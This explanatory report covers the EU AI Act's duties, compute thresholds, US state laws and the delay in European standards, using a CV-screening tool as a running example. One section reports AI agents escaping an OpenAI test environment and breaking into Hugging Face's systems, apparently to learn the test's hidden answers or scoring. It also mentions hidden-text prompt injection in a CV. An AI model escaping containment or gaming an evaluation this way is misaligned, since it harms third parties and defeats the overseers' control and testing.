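# Transparency, robustness and post-deployment monitoring duties in AI regulation and standards

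## What the rules are and whom they bind

Laws, technical standards and frameworks in many countries now call for AI developers to document their systems (transparency), test that they withstand errors and attacks (robustness), and watch them after release (post-deployment monitoring). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed set of these duties. Legislators amended it in July 2026, so most earlier guides give dates that no longer apply. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for developers of the most capable models, and South Korea and China have their own binding rules. Organisations can choose whether to follow the standards and frameworks.

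Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that screens job applications by comparing CVs with a job description and ranking the candidates. The company rents access to the tool's language model from a larger firm instead of training its own. A bank buys the tool to fill vacancies in Madrid. Under the AI Act, each of the three firms has different duties.

The developer of the language model must keep a technical file on the model and give certain information to companies that build on it. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list what each must contain, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. The developer must also publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. The seller of the screening tool has the most duties. Before the first sale, it must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping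 and human oversight, and show that the tool is accurate, robust and secure. After that, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. The bank, which has fewer duties, must use the tool according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to decide about them. The model developer's duties already apply, while the main duties of the seller and the bank start on 2 December 2027.

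*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of arrangement as two distinct regulatory objects, a model and a system, whose providers may be different legal entities. When they are, the seller has to vouch for a product whose central component it did not make and cannot inspect. Article 25(4) of the Act addresses this problem. Legislators restated it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment, which is also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article requires the seller and supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the seller needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendment also made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The parties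 still have to negotiate the agreement's contents themselves, and a small company renting access to a large developer's model may have little leverage.

A company that uses an AI system can also become its provider. If the bank sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants instead of using the specialist tool, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose that the maker did not intend. The bank then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the seller's duties. The chatbot's maker must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank may then have to meet its duties without the maker's help.

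### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines providers and deployers. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. If a company commissions an AI system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A deployer is a person or body, such as a bank, that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity such as polishing a CV with a chatbot at home.

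An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. Since the 2026 amendment, software that serves only user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

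Some of the software a personnel department uses may be high-risk while the rest is not. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover dozens of cases. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can review and override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A background-check tool that sorts applicants into risk categories is also high-risk. Programs that only schedule interviews or file the contents of CVs in a searchable database are exempt because they perform narrow procedural tasks. A program that helps a job-seeker tailor a CV falls outside the category because the employer is not involved. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that leaving the final decision to a human does not by itself take an employer's tool out of the high-risk class.

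A provider that relies on an exemption must still write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), but negotiators kept it in a lighter form.

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models. These models show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical example. A model's provider has duties regardless of how the model is later used, so the developer in the example would have them even if no employer ever bought a screening tool. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, have further duties because the Act treats these models as posing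 "systemic risk".

### Requirements, assessment, supervision

The Act's structure comes from European product safety law, which has governed machines and toys for decades. The legislature sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as robustness and effective human oversight. European standards bodies then write the technical detail. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

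The provider then completes a conformity assessment before sale to show whether the system meets the requirements. It also signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark familiar from electrical goods, and in most Annex III cases registers the system. After that, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order corrections, while the provider collects and reviews experience from actual use. If the provider later makes a change that the first assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, the law treats the change as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment.

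The provider of the CV tool carries out the assessment itself, checking its product against the requirements without an outside inspector. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently fall within the remit of notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate. Systems embedded in regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law, and the 2026 amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a third-party assessment. The technical file and later supervision therefore have to provide most of the scrutiny that a hiring tool would otherwise get from an outside inspection.

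This sequence does not apply to general-purpose models, which need no conformity assessment or CE mark. Their providers must document the models and disclose information about them, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. The AI Office also supervises many systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. In the example, a national authority supervises the CV tool, but the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model if the language-model developer sold the tool itself.

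The product-safety approach suits products that do not change after they leave the factory. AI agents plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, and they may adjust their behaviour as they go. Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". A provider has to distinguish adaptation it planned for from a substantial modification, and it cannot do so without a record of the changes. This is practitioners' interpretation of the statute, written when most of the relevant standards were still working drafts. Regulators cannot test it against a hiring agent until the requirements begin to apply.

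### The amended European timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Most of the remaining rules began to apply that day, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

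The requirements for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III were also due to apply from that date, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. For systems in Annex I products, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original text. Machinery is now almost entirely outside the regime, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

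In the preamble, legislators explained that the standards providers would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements meant to receive and check the results. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised implementation costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards were late. The Commission ordered the high-risk standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

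The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on it on 7 May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start once it found that standards and guidance were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. These give companies certainty, but the requirements will now apply on those dates even if the standards are late a third time. The requirements themselves barely changed, and Freshfields advised clients not to treat the extra time as a reason to wait.

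The exemption for older systems may matter as much as the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, what counts is the date the first unit was placed on the market. If the screening company lawfully sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. But software usually changes within two years, and the preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so retraining the ranking model could well end the exemption. This gives companies that want to keep the exemption a reason not to change their designs. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has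 not changed.

### The other instruments

Outside the EU the picture is more varied, both in legal force and in what each instrument regulates.

| Instrument | Force | Whom it addresses | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Binding | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 |
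| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on large ones | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
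| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures and labelling rules | Binding | Companies offering generative AI services to the public; for labelling, also platforms that spread the content | Since August 2023; labelling since September 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Voluntary | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | First version January 2023 |
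| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; outside auditors can certify compliance | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Published December 2023 |

South Korea's act is the most similar to the European one. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring, so the screening tool would probably fall under it. The three American state laws apply to developers of very large models, regardless of who uses the models. In the example, they could bind the firm that trained the language model, if it is big enough, but would not bind the seller of the tool. They require the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*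 (July 2026). The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 address how an organisation manages AI in general, so a company can follow either of them faithfully without showing that any particular product works.

Colorado came closest to a European-style law on high-risk uses, but its AI Act of 2024 never took effect. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026) and replaced it with a narrower act on automated decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026) expects the new act to apply from 1 January 2027. Mills (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because the AI company xAI had challenged the old act in court, but the attorney general's October draft rules kept the January date.

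Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September Senate draft that would also displace the state laws and would let the federal government stop the release of dangerous models. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by then, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, thought quick action unlikely.

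## Which models are covered, and from what moment

The duties of the language-model developer in the hiring example depend on how much computing power it used to train the model and whether it has put the model on the market. The EU and the American states set different thresholds for computing power. Lawyers disagree about when a model counts as being on the market, and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026 made that disagreement urgent.

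### Counting training operations

Lawmakers use the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough guide to how dangerous it could be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that larger training runs have produced stronger capabilities, many of which, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. A developer can also work out the total before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

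The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends partly on a lower threshold, which the Commission's July 2025 guidelines set at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and the Illinois law addresses the same category of large frontier developer. The revenue test keeps universities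 and start-ups out of this category, but it would also exclude a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue.

A standard formula gives a quick estimate of training operations:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N should count only the active ones.

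For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one. The developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU, but SB 53 would not treat the model as a frontier model. The developer would need about 83 trillion training tokens to pass California's 10^26 threshold with a model of the same size.

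The formula works best for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers now put much more compute into later stages, where they generate artificial training data, train models on the outputs of other models, and improve reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, and the Commission's guidelines also include post-training and synthetic data. A developer close to a threshold therefore needs its own records of compute. Most laboratories keep these figures secret, so outsiders can only guess.

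### Capable models below the line

Anthropic partly disclosed its training compute on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

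Under California's SB 53, one model above 10^26 FLOPs is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the law requires a published report for each new *frontier model*, and a Claude model below 10^26 is not one, however capable it is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss strong models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

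Nobody outside Anthropic can check these numbers, but the company does not obviously gain from them. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', whose training it believes is less efficient.

The statement is a weaker objection to the EU threshold, because a model can use far fewer than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25, as the worked example does. But if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, strong models will eventually fall below the EU threshold too.

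Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models will exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would relieve developers of unremarkable models, but it would also exempt the efficient models that Anthropic describes. Because no single number solves both problems, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended from the outset that regulators update the figure and combine it with other measures.

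The other simple measures also have weaknesses. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But more efficient training lowers cost as well as compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

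### Designation by capability

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

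A provider whose model crosses the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties stay in place, and the provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole statute.

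Designation seems to be the right way to cover a small, efficient and very capable model. It is slower than a presumption because officials have to gather evidence and justify a decision about each model, and they may need the developer's help to do so. Designation appears to be unused so far. Accounts of the AI Office's first months of enforcement describe information requests and preparations for formal investigations, but no designations based on capability.

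California has no equivalent procedure. SB 53 instead requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to include as one of the choices that will shape the law for years.

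### Open weights and fine-tuning

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Open-weight models make this easy, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

Under the Act, releasing a model for free still places it on the market if the release happens in the course of a commercial activity, wherever the provider is based. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, can therefore be a provider just as OpenAI can. Developers who use a genuinely free and open-source licence, and publish the weights along with information on architecture and use, do not have to prepare the technical file or the information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.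 The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Because it is hard to work out who qualifies, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, includes an interactive tool to help.

When someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, the original developer remains the provider of the original model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

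Suppose the seller of the CV tool fine-tunes the 200-billion-parameter model above on one billion tokens of job applications. By the same formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original training compute. The seller would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to exceed a third of the original compute, so it does not become the provider of a *model*, though it is still the provider of a high-risk *system*. A company that did exceed that threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the result was a model with systemic risk, in which case the full set of duties would apply.

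The test keeps thousands of small firms out of a regime that legislators designed for large laboratories, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Very little training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so a person can make an open model considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider. The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this does not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

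SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model has trained its own frontier model. The revenue test would still exempt most such companies from the heavier duties.

### From the first training run to release

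The AI Act's central event for a general-purpose model is "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making the model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A system, unlike a model, also comes under the Act when its provider puts it into service, either by supplying it to a deployer for first use or by using it in the EU for the provider's own purposes.

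Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the regulation does not apply to work done before release "on the market".

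The research exemption has a gap for academics, who often publish their models on GitHub or Hugging Face along with their papers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that this may subject them to the duties of a commercial provider, which they lack the time and budget to meet.

The Commission's position on the largest models sounds different. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two statements are compatible if release brings a model under the Act and the provider must then also answer for how it managed risk during development. Article 52 supports this reading, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross the compute threshold,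 which can happen long before release.

The Code of Practice sets out what the provider should do in that period. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, and to proceed with its development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their report to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months.

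It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release, and laboratories now use their own models to help build the next ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the question open. The best textual argument for coverage is that "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. But that phrase applies to systems, so a regulator would have to treat the internal tool built around the model as a system. The provider must also use it in the EU, which is an obstacle if the laboratory is in San Francisco. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply because it also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, for example by the company's staff there.

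Pistillo concluded that internal deployment brings a system or model under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, while testing before internal deployment arguably does not. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives this conclusion mixed support. It excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital guides interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself, so a court could limit the statement about systemic risk to models already on the market.

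SB 53 is clearer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, even if it sells nothing. A large frontier developer's published framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months. The public report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

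### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, AI agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented". The Next Web reported that the agents wanted the hidden answers to their test. The independent evaluator METR found instead that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Anthropic and Google later reported that their own models had gained access to outside organisations during tests.

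Incidents of this kind are likely to involve unreleased models, because developers sensibly test for dangerous abilities before release. A new model may therefore first attempt a serious attack when, on the ordinary reading of Article 2(8), the Act does not yet apply.

The lawyers who dispute the Commission's reach rely on this. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to regard an agent as put into service because it had escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews reporting. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made the related point to Soares that the Act is product legislation, whose concepts presuppose that a company has brought something to market. Gori noted that under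 the EU's separate product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and the OpenAI incident did affect customers in the EU. The comparison is a good reason to give a regulator this power, but it is little evidence that the legislature did so. Placing on the market means supplying a product, and a company does not supply one when its agents break into somebody else's servers.

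A second argument fits the text better. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, quoted by Bloomberg, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be evidence of how the provider handled the model's risks, whether or not the escape counted as a release. This argument is strongest for models that the company has placed on the European market, or later does. That may help the Commission, because The Next Web identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) protects it much less. For a model that never reaches the market, the Commission would need something like Pistillo's reading of internal deployment.

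Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies kept its commitments. This would avoid some of the argument about the moment of release, though a voluntary code cannot extend the statute's scope.

By early December the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was preparing formal investigations. These could open that month or in January, Stanciuc reported, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A decision would be the first official answer on how far the testing exemption extends, and the companies could challenge it in the EU courts.

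California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but it did not cover the incident either. State officials said the hack fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, blaming the break-in on a lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

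## How standards and codes give legal duties their detail

A company that knows a law applies to it must still work out what the law requires of its product. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but engineers cannot test a product against that phrase as written.

Suppose the seller of the CV-screening tool tests the tool's robustness. Its engineers take 1,000 applications and change each one in ways that should not matter. They convert the file to another format, add two spelling mistakes and move the education section below the work history. The tool ranks both sets, and 6 of the 50 candidates on the original shortlist are missing from the second one. Trivial changes therefore removed 12% of the shortlisted candidates, but the engineers cannot tell whether that is too many, because the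 Act sets no limit. The Act does mention inputs designed to mislead a system, such as a line of hidden text telling the language model to rank a candidate first, but it does not specify how many such attacks the tool must withstand.

Legislators deliberately left this gap for European standards to fill, following a policy called the New Approach that has shaped EU product laws since 1985. The same robustness requirement can then apply to a hiring tool and a medical scanner, and experts can update the tests without amending the law. The drawback is that people outside the legislature decide what "appropriate" means.

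### From request to presumption of conformity

The European Commission begins by sending a formal request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards institutes such as France's AFNOR. Its request of May 2023, which it replaced with an amended version in 2025, covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

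JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national institutes and try to reach consensus on each text. Seven European Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit, take part as observers. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain what the law requires but neither vote nor draft. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

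When a draft is ready, the national institutes open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote. If they approve the text, the two organisations publish it as a European standard.

Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act, because the Commission must first review the standard. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which the standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not reinterpret the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to requirements in the Act. Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

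From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a cited standard prescribed robustness tests and the CV tool passed them. An authority that still considered the tool too fragile would have to prove that it fell short of Article 15. Without the standard, the seller would have to justify its choice of tests and its view that losing 12% of the shortlist is acceptable.

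According to the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements covered by a cited standard, or by the part of it that the provider follows. The presumption is also rebuttable, and the standards remain voluntary. A large company with its own testing laboratory may prefer to show compliance without them. A small company will rarely have the staff to do so, which can make the standards nearly compulsory for it.

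### Which standards are ready

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, has been adopted and gained legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to make sure its products meet the requirements. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains, and supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act. The seller of the CV tool can therefore find out how to organise its testing more than a year before the duty applies, but not yet how robust the ranking has to be.

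The others are drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN". Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed them in July 2026. iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives exact dates for the cybersecurity draft.

| Standard | Subject | Main article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 |
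| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent to enquiry 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
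| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

Many older guides describe prEN 18229-2 as the standard on accuracy and robustness, but on the Luxembourg list that number belongs to a draft on transparency. No draft on the list has robustness in its title. The list includes only major projects, so the robustness text may be elsewhere among the 35 standards that JTC 21 had in development.

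The delays led CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two shortcuts that their technical boards adopted on 14–16 October 2025, aiming to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if a draft did well in the public enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote and publish it.

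When members use the second shortcut and skip the vote, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. An outside commenter, such as a trade union, that spots a serious flaw during the enquiry might therefore see the flawed version published, and perhaps cited, before it is revised. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

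Even with the shortcuts, some standards will miss the target. The cybersecurity draft was due to reach the enquiry stage in August 2025 but got there more than eight months late. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If it took as long to cite a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027, providers would have seven to eight months to apply it before the high-risk rules start. They would have much less time to apply a standard published later in 2027.

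If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41, which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard failed its review. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment also calls on the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws, so that a maker of medical devices, for instance, does not have to test and document the same thing twice.

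### Why existing international standards fell short

JTC 21 could build on existing international standards. The AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 44 standards by July 2026, and CEN can adopt an international standard in full, which European policy prefers. But researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, found that most of the existing work did not fit the Act. The main reason, according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

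The difference starts with the definition of risk. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

If the CV tool tends to rank applicants over 55 too low, a company assessing the risk to its own objectives would consider the chance of a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. Rejected applicants seldom learn why, so that chance may be small, and the company could reasonably accept the risk. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not any of them complains. Two competent risk managers could therefore apply their different rules correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

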